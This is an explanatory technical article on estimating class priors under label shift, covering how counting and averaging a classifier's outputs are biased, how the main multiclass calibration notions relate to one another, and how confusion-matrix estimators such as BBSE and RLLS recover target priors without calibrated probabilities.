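# How much classifier calibration is needed to estimate class priors under distribution shift

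## Why does estimating class priors depend on a classifier's probabilities?

Class prior estimation, also called quantification or label shift estimation, is the task of finding what share of an unlabeled population belongs to each of several classes. Each share is called a class prior, or prevalence. The usual tool is a classifier trained on a different, labeled population. Epidemiologists were already doing a version of this task in the 1960s, when they estimated how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect screening test.

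Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, introduce the problem with the example of an outbreak. A clinic has a classifier that reliably predicts from a patient's symptoms whether they have a certain disease. During the outbreak, the disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a larger share of the clinic's patients have it, so a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have the disease. The clinic needs to estimate how common the disease has become using only the old classifier and its new patients' symptoms, without any confirmed diagnoses.

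Sometimes the class priors are all a researcher needs. In *Learning to Quantify*, Esuli, Fabris and colleagues (2023) describe a market researcher who surveys people about onions in cheeseburgers and only wants to know how many like them, not which ones. In other cases, the priors are used to correct the classifier, whose outputs depend on how common each class was in its training data. Estimating priors also matters in evaluating language models, where one model often grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the share of answers the judge marks correct is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that audits language models for authoritarian leanings, corrects its classifier's counts for this reason.

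### What changes and what stays fixed

Each input $x$ (the symptoms) has a class $y$ (ill or healthy). The source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ describes the population that supplied the labelled data, and the target distribution $p_t(x,y)$ describes the population whose class priors $p_t(y)$ we want to estimate. We have only inputs from the target. A probabilistic classifier $f$ takes an input and returns a probability for each class, and these sum to one. Its output $f_y(x)$ estimates $p_s(y \mid x)$, the probability that a member of the source population with input $x$ belongs to class $y$.

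Even complete knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs is not enough to determine the target priors. As Tasche (2017) notes in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, one must also assume that the target shares some property with the source. The literature mostly uses two such assumptions, which are nearly mirror images of each other.

Under label shift, the class priors change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same:

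$$p_s(y) \neq p_t(y), \qquad p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y).$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each class given the input stays the same:

$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x).$$

Whether label shift or covariate shift is plausible depends largely on the direction of causation. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, explains that label shift suits problems where the class causes the input, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the class. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak is a natural case of label shift. Air pressure and humidity cause snow, so using a snow forecaster in a new climate more plausibly involves covariate shift.

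Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so anything computed from those inputs does too, including the classifier's output. Almost every estimator in this field relies on this. For example, a classifier that misses 16% of ill patients before the outbreak also misses 16% of them during it. Its error rate within each class carries over to the target, but its overall error rate and the meaning of its probabilities can change.

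### From source probabilities to target probabilities

Suppose for a moment that somebody already knows the target priors. The class weight of a class is its target prior divided by its source prior,

$$w_y = \frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)},$$

so a class that has doubled its share has weight 2. With the weights in hand, correcting the classifier is a matter of Bayes' rule. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction by writing the distribution of inputs within a class twice, once in source terms and once in target terms. Label shift makes the two equal:

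$$\frac{p_s(y \mid x)\,p_s(x)}{p_s(y)} = \frac{p_t(y \mid x)\,p_t(x)}{p_t(y)}.$$

Solving for $p_t(y \mid x)$ leaves the factor $p_s(x)/p_t(x)$, which is unknown but is the same for every class. Since the target probabilities must sum to one, it drops out:

$$p_t(y \mid x) = \frac{w_y\,p_s(y \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_s(j \mid x)}.$$

So the update multiplies each source probability by the weight of its class and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one clinic visitor in ten had the disease when the classifier was trained and three in ten have it now, the weights are 3 for the ill and 7/9 for the healthy. A patient whose symptoms used to mean a 40% chance of disease now has a chance of $3 \times 0.4$ divided by $3 \times 0.4 + \tfrac{7}{9} \times 0.6$, which is 72%.

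The correction is necessary however good the classifier is. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which two classes are split 50/50 in the source and 20/80 in the target. The best possible classifier for the source gives exactly right probabilities there, but wrong ones on the target until the weights are applied. Saerens and colleagues considered a more practical case, the case-control study, in which researchers deliberately recruit as many ill people as healthy ones. The training prior is then one half by design, while the prior in the wider population is unknown.

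That is the difficulty in general. The update needs the weights, the weights need the target priors, and the target priors are the unknown.

### A running example

We can measure the error in a small example based on one in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020). There are two classes, and the input is a single number. Inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 1 in class 0 and mean −1 in class 1. Each class makes up half of the source, but class 0 makes up 80% of the target, so the class weights are 1.6 and 0.4. A good estimator has to recover the 80% without target labels.

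The classifier uses only the sign of $x$, predicting class 0 when $x$ is zero or more and class 1 otherwise. A normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1 is positive 84.1% of the time, so the classifier is right for 84.1% of each class. Among source inputs with a positive sign, 84.1% belong to class 0, and among those with a negative sign, 15.9% do. The classifier outputs these two numbers as its probabilities of class 0, so it is calibrated on the source. In the two-class case, calibration means that each probability matches the actual class frequency among the inputs that receive it.

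### Counting predicted labels

The obvious way to estimate a class prior is to run the classifier on the target data and count how many examples it assigns to that class. If it labels 300 of 1,000 patients as ill, the estimated prior for illness is 30%.

In the running example, 84.1% of the target's class 0 members get the right label, and 15.9% of its class 1 members wrongly get the label 0. The share that the classifier assigns to class 0 is

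$$0.8 \times 0.841 + 0.2 \times 0.159 \approx 0.70.$$

Counting is off by ten percentage points, and more data will not help, because 0.70 is what it returns on the entire target population, with no sampling error. Counting therefore lacks Fisher consistency, the property of being exactly right when applied to the whole population. Tasche argues that an estimator should at the very least have this property, and that lacking it is reason enough to dismiss an estimator.

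A class's count is right when as many members wrongly enter it as wrongly leave it. Both numbers depend on the class priors, which have just changed. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that, for two classes with fixed error rates, counting is unbiased at only one prior, which equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Here that is 0.159 divided by 0.318, or one half.

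A perfect classifier would count perfectly, but among imperfect classifiers, the more accurate one does not always give the better count. Esuli and colleagues compare a classifier that makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives with one that makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives. The second makes fewer mistakes, but the first counts exactly right because its errors cancel. Setting the decision threshold in advance can't ensure this balance, because the threshold that balances the errors depends on the target prior, as Forman (2005) points out in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*. Forman also trained a text classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative documents. It reached nearly 90% on the F-measure, a standard accuracy score, but still overestimated or underestimated the number of positives whenever the test set departed from an even split.

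Esuli and colleagues trained nine classifiers on film reviews, varying the share of positive reviews in the training data from 10% to 90%, and applied each to test samples that ranged from 0% to 100% positive. The share of reviews classified as positive always fell between the true share and the training share, and was very often closer to the training share. Matching the training share to the target may not remove the error, however. When Forman held the target at 20% positive across 21 text classification tasks, counting was most accurate with about 30% positives in training.

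For rare classes, the error can be about as large as the true prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that labels online content and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless items. If one item in a thousand violates the policy, about half of the flagged items are false detections, and the measured prevalence is 90% too high even though the model misses a tenth of the real violations.

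### Averaging predicted probabilities

Counting predicted classes discards information, since a 51% case and a 99% case both count as one. To use that information, we can instead estimate the prior of class $y$ as the average of $f_y(x)$ over the target inputs. David Lewis, who worked on text classification, recommended in 1995 that anyone who has estimates of class membership and wants a count use those estimates directly.

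On the source this works, because calibrated probabilities average out to the true class shares. On the target of the running example, about 70.5% of inputs have a positive sign and receive 0.841, while the remaining 29.5% receive 0.159. The average is

$$0.705 \times 0.841 + 0.295 \times 0.159 \approx 0.64,$$

which is further from 0.80 than the count was. Forman had dismissed averaging without testing it, on the grounds that probabilities calibrated for one class distribution lose their calibration under another. Esuli and colleagues think the criticism well taken, and a short calculation bears it out.

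Let $f$ now stand for the probability of class 0 alone, let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the source and target priors of that class, and suppose $f$ is calibrated on the source. Then $f$ averages $\pi_s$ over the source, and the source average of $f$ counted only where the class really is 0 equals the source average of $f^2$. Dividing by the class shares gives the mean output within each class: $\mathbb{E}_s[f^2]/\pi_s$ in class 0 and $(\pi_s - \mathbb{E}_s[f^2])/(1-\pi_s)$ in class 1. Label shift leaves both means alone. Mixing them in the target's proportions and simplifying gives

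$$\mathbb{E}_t[f] = \pi_s + R\,(\pi_t - \pi_s), \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s(f)}{\pi_s(1-\pi_s)}.$$

The average therefore moves only a fraction $R$ of the way from the source prior to the target prior. $R$ is 1 only when every output is 0 or 1 and correct. In the running example $R$ is 0.466, so when the true prior shifts by 0.30, the average moves by only 0.14. A classifier that used the exact value of $x$ and output the true $p_s(y \mid x)$ would have a larger $R$ and a smaller bias, but some bias would remain because the two classes overlap.

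The same arithmetic for other targets shows how strongly both estimators cling to the source's even split:

| True share of class 0 in the target | Counting | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

In the last row, every member of the target belongs to class 0, but averaging still assigns more than a quarter of them to class 1.

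If the sign were the whole input and the change were a covariate shift, 0.64 would be the right answer. The observable target data would be the same in both cases, with 70.5% positive signs, so we can distinguish them only by what we assume about the shift.

### The circle, and the way out of it

Moreo proves that averaging a classifier's outputs over the target gives the exact class prior if the classifier is calibrated on the target, because each group of inputs with the same output then contributes its true number of class members. In the running example, applying the Bayes update with the true weights changes 0.841 to 0.955 and 0.159 to 0.430, and the average of the updated outputs over the target is the true prior, 0.80.

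But the update requires the target class priors, which are what we are trying to estimate. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) describes the same circularity for counting. Counting predictions to estimate how the class shares changed requires accurate predictions on the target, which in turn require knowing how the shares changed.

Better estimators avoid this circularity by using what label shift holds fixed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two dominant approaches that can start from an already trained classifier. Confusion-matrix estimation measures the classifier's error rates on labelled source data and uses them to correct the biased count. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the target priors that make the classifier's outputs on the target most probable, using the probabilities themselves in the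 calculation. If the sign classifier output 0.95 where the source frequency is 0.841, its predicted labels and error rates would stay the same, but the likelihood would change. What must be true of a classifier's probabilities for either kind of estimator to return 0.80?

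## What do the different notions of calibration require?

With more than two classes, the usual requirement that probabilities be calibrated can mean any of several conditions, some stronger than others. Each condition compares predicted probabilities with actual class frequencies in the source population, but they differ in how they group inputs before comparing. For example, a three-class classifier outputs three probabilities for each input, and we can group inputs by all three, by one of them, or only by the largest.

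Each row in the example tables below is a group of inputs that receive the same prediction, and the groups are equally common in the source.

### Canonical and class-wise calibration

Canonical calibration groups inputs by the full vector of predicted probabilities. For every vector $q$ that the classifier outputs and every class $y$,

$$P_s(y \mid f(x) = q) = q_y.$$

If 1,000 source inputs receive the prediction (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), about 200, 600 and 200 of them should belong to the three classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call this infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, because the number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of classes. Researchers therefore often use weaker notions of calibration.

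Class-wise calibration takes one class at a time and groups inputs by the probability of that class alone:

$$P_s(y \mid f_y(x) = a) = a \quad \text{for each class } y.$$

Canonical calibration implies this, because if the frequency of a class is $a$ in every group that assigns it probability $a$, it is also $a$ when we pool those groups. The converse fails. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, show this with six groups, but three are enough:

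| Group | Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) |
| B | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.0, 0.4, 0.6) |
| C | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) |

Class 1 has a predicted probability of 0.2 in groups A and B. It makes up 40% of A and none of B, so it makes up 20% of the two groups combined. The errors for classes 2 and 3 cancel in the same way, so the classifier is class-wise calibrated, even though none of its three predicted distributions matches the class frequencies in its group.

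### Calibration of the predicted class

Often people use only the class with the highest probability, $c(x)$, and that probability, $h(x)$, known as the confidence. Top-label calibration groups inputs by both:

$$P_s(y = c(x) \mid c(x), h(x)) = h(x).$$

This ignores how the classifier divides the remaining probability. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of an image classifier in a self-driving car, with the classes "no creature", "person" and "animal". The predictions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have the same top class and confidence, but the car might need to behave differently. The following classifier is top-label calibrated, although it never gives animals any probability and a tenth of the images contain one:

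| Group | Predicted (none, person, animal) | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | (0.9, 0.0, 0.1) |
| B | (0.2, 0.8, 0.0) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |

Confidence calibration groups by the confidence alone, whatever the predicted class:

$$P_s(y = c(x) \mid h(x)) = h(x).$$

Gupta and Ramdas argue that confidence calibration is of little use to someone acting on a prediction. If a patient is told they have disease D with probability 0.6, confidence calibration guarantees only that 60% of patients given any diagnosis with that probability were diagnosed correctly. In their example, half of the patients are told they have disease 1 and half disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second 100%, so the classifier is confidence calibrated, but its confidence is off by 0.4 for every patient.

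A milder version occurs in real classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. Among images with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy almost matched the average confidence of 0.545. But within this group, accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted class 1 and about 0.9 when it predicted class 8. Across four networks, the average calibration gap was often two to three times as large when measured separately for each predicted class.

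Mean calibration does not group inputs at all. It requires only that the average prediction over the whole source match the class priors:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[f_y(x)] = p_s(y) \quad \text{for each class } y.$$

One example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues is both confidence calibrated and mean calibrated, but neither top-label nor class-wise calibrated:

| Group | Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies |
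|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| B | (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |

The classifier's confidence is 0.6 in both groups, and its accuracy is 70% in A and 50% in B, or 60% overall. The predictions and the actual class frequencies both average (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). But all six predicted probabilities are wrong. The two groups have different predicted probabilities for every class, so a class-wise check evaluates them separately and detects the errors.

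### Which notions imply which

Canonical calibration implies all the others. Class-wise calibration implies mean calibration, and top-label calibration implies confidence calibration. No other implications hold among the five. The self-driving example shows that top-label calibration doesn't guarantee even mean calibration.

Nor does class-wise calibration guarantee even confidence calibration. A class with a probability above one half is always the predicted class, so for those predictions a class-wise check is also a top-label check. Below one half, class-wise calibration can pool inputs where the class came first with inputs where it came second:

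| Group | Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| B | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| C | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |

This classifier is class-wise calibrated because class 1 makes up 40% of groups A and B combined, as predicted, and the frequencies of the other classes also match their predicted probabilities. But it is not confidence-calibrated, because only group A has a confidence of 0.4, and the classifier is right half of the time in that group.

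With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so either one determines the whole vector, as do the predicted class and its confidence together. Canonical, class-wise and top-label calibration are therefore equivalent. Confidence calibration is not equivalent to them, because it pools a prediction of 0.7 for one class with a prediction of 0.7 for the other. Vaicenavicius and colleagues mistakenly say that it is equivalent here too.

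The sign classifier from the running example is a counterexample when we apply it to the target, where class 0 makes up 80%. Among inputs with a positive sign, 95.5% belong to class 0, and among those with a negative sign, 57.0% belong to class 1. The classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 84.1% in both cases. But it is right for 84.1% of each class, and therefore for 84.1% of the target overall, which matches its confidence. Checking only confidence calibration would not reveal that both probabilities are wrong.

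### A common form

All these notions are versions of one condition. Define the residual for class $y$ as 1 minus $f_y(x)$ if the input belongs to class $y$, and $-f_y(x)$ if it doesn't. Calibration means that the residual averages to zero within each group. Equivalently, the residual averages to zero over the whole source after we multiply it by any bounded function of whatever defines the groups. Writing $Y$ for the true class and $\phi$ for these multipliers, or test functions, the general condition is

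$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_y \big(\mathbf{1}[Y=y] - f_y(x)\big)\,\phi_y(x)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } \phi \text{ in a chosen set.}$$

The two statements are equivalent. If the residual averages to zero in every group, multiplying it by a number that is constant within each group leaves those averages at zero. Conversely, if the test function is the group's average residual, the condition requires the mean square of those averages to be zero, so each average must be zero.

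A larger set of test functions gives a stronger notion:

| Notion | Test functions |
|---|---|
| Equality with the true $p_s(y \mid x)$ | Any function of the input |
| Canonical | Any function of the full vector $f(x)$ |
| Class-wise | For each class, any function of $f_y(x)$ alone |
| Top-label | Any function of $c(x)$ and $h(x)$, applied only to the predicted class's residual |
| Confidence | Any function of $h(x)$, applied only to the predicted class's residual |
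| Mean | Constants, one for each class |

This form makes it easier to see how much calibration a particular calculation needs. For example, the formula for the bias of averaging in the previous section relied on two facts about a calibrated two-class classifier. First, the source average of $f$ is $\pi_s$, which is the condition with a constant test function. Second, the source average of $f$, with $f$ counted as zero outside class 0, equals the source average of $f^2$, which is the condition with $f$ itself as the test function. The formula therefore holds for any classifier that meets these two conditions, even if it is not calibrated.

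Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a different general form, the calibration lens. A lens turns the original problem into a simpler one, for example by merging ten classes into three. The classifier is calibrated under that lens if it is canonically calibrated on the simpler problem. A classifier that is canonically calibrated on the original problem is calibrated under every lens.

### Calibration, accuracy and the true probabilities

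A calibrated classifier need not be accurate. One that ignores its input and always outputs the source priors is canonically calibrated, because its only group is the whole source population. More generally, Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that the predictor $p_s(y \mid g(x))$ is canonically calibrated for any function $g$ of the input. If $g$ is constant, this predictor outputs the priors. If $g$ gives every input a different value, it outputs the true posterior $p_s(y \mid x)$. There are usually infinitely many calibrated classifiers between these extremes.

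The running example has at least three:

- The constant prediction of 0.5 is right half of the time.
- The sign classifier is right 84.1% of the time.
- The true posterior for class 0, which is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, is also right 84.1% of the time, because it exceeds one half exactly when $x$ is positive.

The sign classifier and the true posterior have the same accuracy and are both calibrated, but the posterior carries more information. It gives class 0 a probability of 0.55 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.98 at $x = 2$, while the sign classifier outputs 0.841 for both. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration, since changing the sign classifier's 0.841 to 0.95 would make it miscalibrated but leave its predicted labels the same.

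For some models, a classifier whose output varies with the input is calibrated only if it equals the true posterior. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider logistic curves for this same pair of normal distributions and find that only the true posterior and the constant 0.5 are calibrated. Any logistic curve that isn't flat gives each input a different output, so each group of inputs with the same output contains a single value, and the class frequency in that group is the posterior at that value.

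We can also make a calibrated classifier coarser without losing calibration by dividing its possible outputs into cells and replacing each output with the source average within its cell. The residual averages to zero for every output in a cell, so it averages to zero over the whole cell. Garg and colleagues state this rule for any partition of the inputs, but in general the cells have to come from the classifier's outputs. For example, if we split the inputs of the sign classifier at $x = 1$ instead of at 0, its average output above 1 is 0.841, but 95.6% of those inputs belong to class 0. Any partition of the inputs works if the classifier outputs the true posterior, as it did in the experiment where Garg and colleagues used the rule.

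### Papers use the same names differently

Definitions of calibration vary between papers. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines "complete calibration" as predicted probabilities that equal the true posterior for every input and class. This is stronger than the canonical calibration of Garg and colleagues, and the sign classifier satisfies only the canonical version. The 2026 paper cites Garg and colleagues for the claim that maximum likelihood estimation requires complete calibration, but they prove that canonical calibration is sufficient, provided the classifier's outputs also distinguish the classes well enough. The 2026 paper also defines confidence and class-wise calibration by comparison with the true posterior, so its versions of both are stronger than the usual ones.

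It also introduces "top label calibration in changing prior", a condition on predicted labels rather than probabilities, which requires that the most probable class be correct after the Bayes update. Elsewhere, "top-label calibration" often means confidence calibration, as in Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that some machine learning work calls a classifier that meets only the confidence condition "perfectly calibrated". Garg and colleagues use "marginal calibration" for the class-wise notion.

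"Bias-corrected calibration" refers to recalibration methods, such as bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), that adjust a trained classifier's outputs using one additive bias for each class. These methods do not define a notion of calibration, and a classifier recalibrated with them may still be miscalibrated.

### What label shift does to calibration

All the definitions so far refer to the source population. Under label shift, the Bayes update from the previous section also applies to each group of inputs that share a prediction $q$, turning the group's source class frequencies into its target class frequencies. If the classifier is canonically calibrated on the source, the source frequencies are $q$, so the target frequencies are the Bayes update of $q$. They equal $q$ only if all the classes to which $q$ gives nonzero probability have the same weight.

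Popordanoska and colleagues observed this loss of calibration in image classifiers. They trained networks on data in which some classes were much rarer than others and tested them on data with equal class shares. Class-wise calibration error rose and accuracy fell.

It also follows that applying the update to the classifier's outputs restores canonical calibration. Every group with source prediction $q$ receives exactly its actual target frequencies, and this remains true if the update gives several groups the same output and we pool them. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* proves the corresponding result when the groups are bins of outputs, and also bounds the error when neither the source frequencies nor the weights are exact. If we measure error in a bin by adding up the absolute errors over all classes, then

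$$\text{target error} \leq 2\kappa \times \text{source error} + \frac{2 \max_y |\hat w_y - w_y|}{\text{smallest nonzero } w_y},$$

where $\hat w$ are the estimated weights and $\kappa$ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero weight. In the running example the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so $\kappa$ is 4 and the bound allows an error on the source to grow eightfold on the target. A strong shift therefore requires a better calibrated classifier, even if we know the weights exactly.

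With three or more classes, class-wise calibration gives no such guarantee. Take the three groups from the beginning of this section, in which each class makes up a third of the source. Suppose that class 3 disappears from the target and classes 1 and 2 each make up half, so the weights are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Updating with these true weights gives:

| Group | Share of target | Updated prediction | Actual target frequencies |
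|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| B | 0.2 | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (0.0, 1.0, 0) |
| C | 0.3 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (1.0, 0.0, 0) |

All three updated predictions are wrong, and pooling no longer cancels the errors. On the source, the classifier gave class 1 a probability of 0.2 in both groups A and B, and their errors cancelled. But the update for one class also depends on the probabilities of the other classes, so A and B now have different predictions for class 1. They are also no longer equally common, because more of B's members belonged to the class that disappeared. The original classifier was top-label calibrated, so top-label calibration doesn't guarantee correct updated predictions either.

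The errors also affect the estimated priors. Even with the correct weights, the updated predictions for class 1 average 0.45 over the target, although the true prior is 0.50. Errors on individual inputs can be much larger. Garg and colleagues construct another class-wise calibrated classifier, with six possible inputs and equal source priors, and shift the priors to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. For one of those inputs, updating with the correct weights gives class 2 a probability of 0.41, but its actual frequency among target examples with that input is 0.80.

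## Which estimators work with an uncalibrated classifier?

Confusion-matrix estimation, which corrects the target counts using error rates measured on the source, can recover the target priors even when the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

### Inverting the error rates

Let $c(x)$ be the class that the classifier predicts for input $x$. Under label shift, the classifier gives the label $i$ to the same share of class $j$ in the source and in the target. The total share of target inputs with the label $i$ is therefore

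$$P_t(c(x)=i) = \sum_j P_s(c(x)=i \mid y=j)\,p_t(j) = \sum_j P_s(c(x)=i,\ y=j)\,w_j.$$

The last step uses $p_t(j) = w_j\,p_s(j)$. The joint probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix $M$, with a row for each predicted class and a column for each true class. If $q$ is the vector of predicted shares on the target, the equation becomes $q = Mw$, so $w = M^{-1}q$. Labelled source data give $M$, unlabelled target data give $q$, and multiplying each weight by its source prior gives the target prior.

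In the running example, the sign classifier labels 70.5% of the target as class 0, and the equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.705\\0.295\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.421&0.079\\0.079&0.421\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_0\\w_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $w_0 = 1.6$ and $w_1 = 0.4$, the true weights. With two classes, we can skip the matrix and subtract the rate at which class 1 wrongly gets the label 0, then divide by the difference between the two classes' rates:

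$$p_t(0) = \frac{0.705 - 0.159}{0.841 - 0.159} = 0.80.$$

The estimate doesn't use the classifier's output probabilities, so it would be the same if the classifier attached 0.95 or 0.60 to a positive sign instead of 0.841.

The method has several names because researchers in several fields developed it independently. Buck and Gart published a version for screening tests in 1966, and Forman called it adjusted classify and count. Lipton, Wang and Smola derived it again in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), calling it black box shift estimation (BBSE), and learned of the earlier versions only after submitting their paper. They added error bounds and applied the method to image classifiers.

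### Using the probabilities without trusting them

The method so far is the hard version, which uses only predicted labels. The soft version uses the predicted probabilities. Here $q$ is the average prediction over the target, and each entry of $M$ is the average probability given to class $i$ over source inputs of class $j$. In the quantification literature, the soft version is called probabilistic adjusted classify and count.

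It doesn't need calibration either. The target average of any function of the input is the average of its class means, weighted by the target priors. Suppose the sign classifier outputs 0.95 for a positive sign and 0.05 for a negative one. Its mean output is then 0.807 in class 0, 0.193 in class 1 and 0.684 over the target, and

$$\frac{0.684-0.193}{0.807-0.193} = 0.80.$$

Any other pair of unequal outputs gives the same result, because changing the pair shifts and stretches all three averages in the same way.

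When the classifier is calibrated, the soft version exactly corrects the bias of plain averaging, which recovered only a fraction $R = 0.466$ of the true shift. With two classes, the difference between the calibrated classifier's mean outputs on each class is also $R$, so dividing the estimated shift by this difference recovers the full shift.

The soft version can also work when the hard one fails. A classifier that outputs 0.3 for a positive sign and 0.2 for a negative one labels everything as class 1. Its predicted labels carry no information, but its mean outputs still differ between the classes. For this reason, Lipton and colleagues suggest using soft predictions when a class is so rare in the source that the classifier never predicts it.

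### What replaces calibration

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones if label shift holds, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the classifier predicts label 0 at different rates for the two classes. With more classes, no column may be a linear combination of the others.

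Calibration doesn't guarantee an invertible confusion matrix. The classifier that always outputs the source priors is canonically calibrated, but both versions of its confusion matrix are singular, and its outputs carry no information about the target priors. The sign classifier with outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 is miscalibrated but still gives the correct target priors.

In practice, estimation also needs a labelled source sample large enough to measure the classifier's error rates. That sample should be separate from the training data, since a network may make far fewer errors on examples it has already seen. Lipton and colleagues train on half of their labelled data and measure the confusion matrix on the other half. They think using the same data for both could be a practical shortcut, but with a small bias that they could not quantify.

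How large a sample is enough depends on how close the matrix is to singular. Consider a much weaker classifier that gives the label 0 to 52% of class 0 and 48% of class 1. On the target it labels 51.2% of inputs as class 0, and the formula still gives $(0.512 - 0.48)/0.04 = 0.80$. But dividing by 0.04 multiplies any error in the predicted share by 25:

| Measurements | Estimated share of class 0 |
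|---|---|
| All exact | 0.80 |
| Predicted share one point too low (0.502) | 0.55 |
| Predicted share one point too high (0.522) | 1.05 |
| Rate for class 0 measured as 0.51 instead of 0.52 | 1.07 |

The values in the last two rows are impossible because they leave a negative share for class 1. For the sign classifier, the same one-point error in the predicted share would move the estimate by only 1.5 points. With 1,000 target inputs and exactly known error rates, the standard error of the estimate is about 2 percentage points for the sign classifier and about 40 for the weak one.

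Lipton and colleagues express this through $\sigma$, the smallest singular value of $M$, which is the least that the matrix stretches any vector of length one. With $k$ classes, $n_s$ labelled source examples and $n_t$ target inputs, they prove that with high probability

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{\text{constant}}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n_s}{n_s} + \frac{k\log n_t}{n_t}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is 0.5 for a perfect classifier, 0.34 for the sign classifier and 0.02 for the weak one. The guarantee applies only when $n_s$ exceeds $80\log n_s/\sigma^2$, which is about 6,000 labelled examples for the sign classifier and 3 million for the weak one. These are worst-case figures, and much smaller samples can work. Still, their ratio gives a rough idea of how much more labelled data a poor classifier needs. Since $\sigma$ depends only on source data, one can check it before collecting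 any target data. The three authors suggest using it to choose between classifiers.

Negative estimates tend to arise for classes that are rare in the target. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero before retraining a classifier, because training with a negative weight would increase the error on that class. To report priors, the clipped estimates must also be rescaled to sum to one. When $\sigma$ falls below a chosen threshold, their algorithm sets every weight to 1, which assumes no shift. Another option is to merge the classes that the classifier can't distinguish and estimate only their combined share.

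### Regularised estimation

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, replace the inversion with a penalised fit, known as RLLS. They write the weights as $w = 1 + \theta$, so that $\theta = 0$ means no shift, and choose

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \|\hat M\theta - \hat b\| + \Delta\|\theta\|,$$

where $\hat b$ is the change in predicted shares from source to target and $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the error in the estimated matrix $\hat M$. The penalty pulls the estimate towards no shift.

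In the weak two-class example, the penalty has no effect if $\Delta$ is below 0.02, the smallest singular value, and the solution is the same as plain inversion. If $\Delta$ is larger, the matrix could be singular given the data, and the solution is $\theta = 0$, which means an estimated prior of 0.50. With more classes, the penalty can also shrink the estimate only partway to zero.

RLLS then multiplies $\hat\theta$ by a factor between 0 and 1. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues set this factor to 0 when the target sample is too small and to 1 otherwise. Their error bound needs no minimum number of source examples, and they calculate that it improves on the earlier bound by a factor of $k$. But RLLS underestimates real shifts when the data are weak. Its estimate of 0.50 in the example is a possible value, but it is still wrong by 30 points.

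### The confusion matrix as a coarse calibration

Dividing each row of the confusion matrix by its total also gives calibrated probabilities, which are the class frequencies among inputs with that predicted label. For inputs that the sign classifier labels as class 0, these are 0.841 for class 0 and 0.159 for class 1. If the classifier had given those inputs a probability of 0.95 for class 0, these frequencies would correct it to 0.841.

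Garg and colleagues point out that the hard version implicitly recalibrates the classifier, whatever its original probabilities were. This works because the class frequencies given any function of the input are canonically calibrated, and here the function is the predicted label. The calibration is coarse because all inputs with the same predicted label receive the same probabilities.

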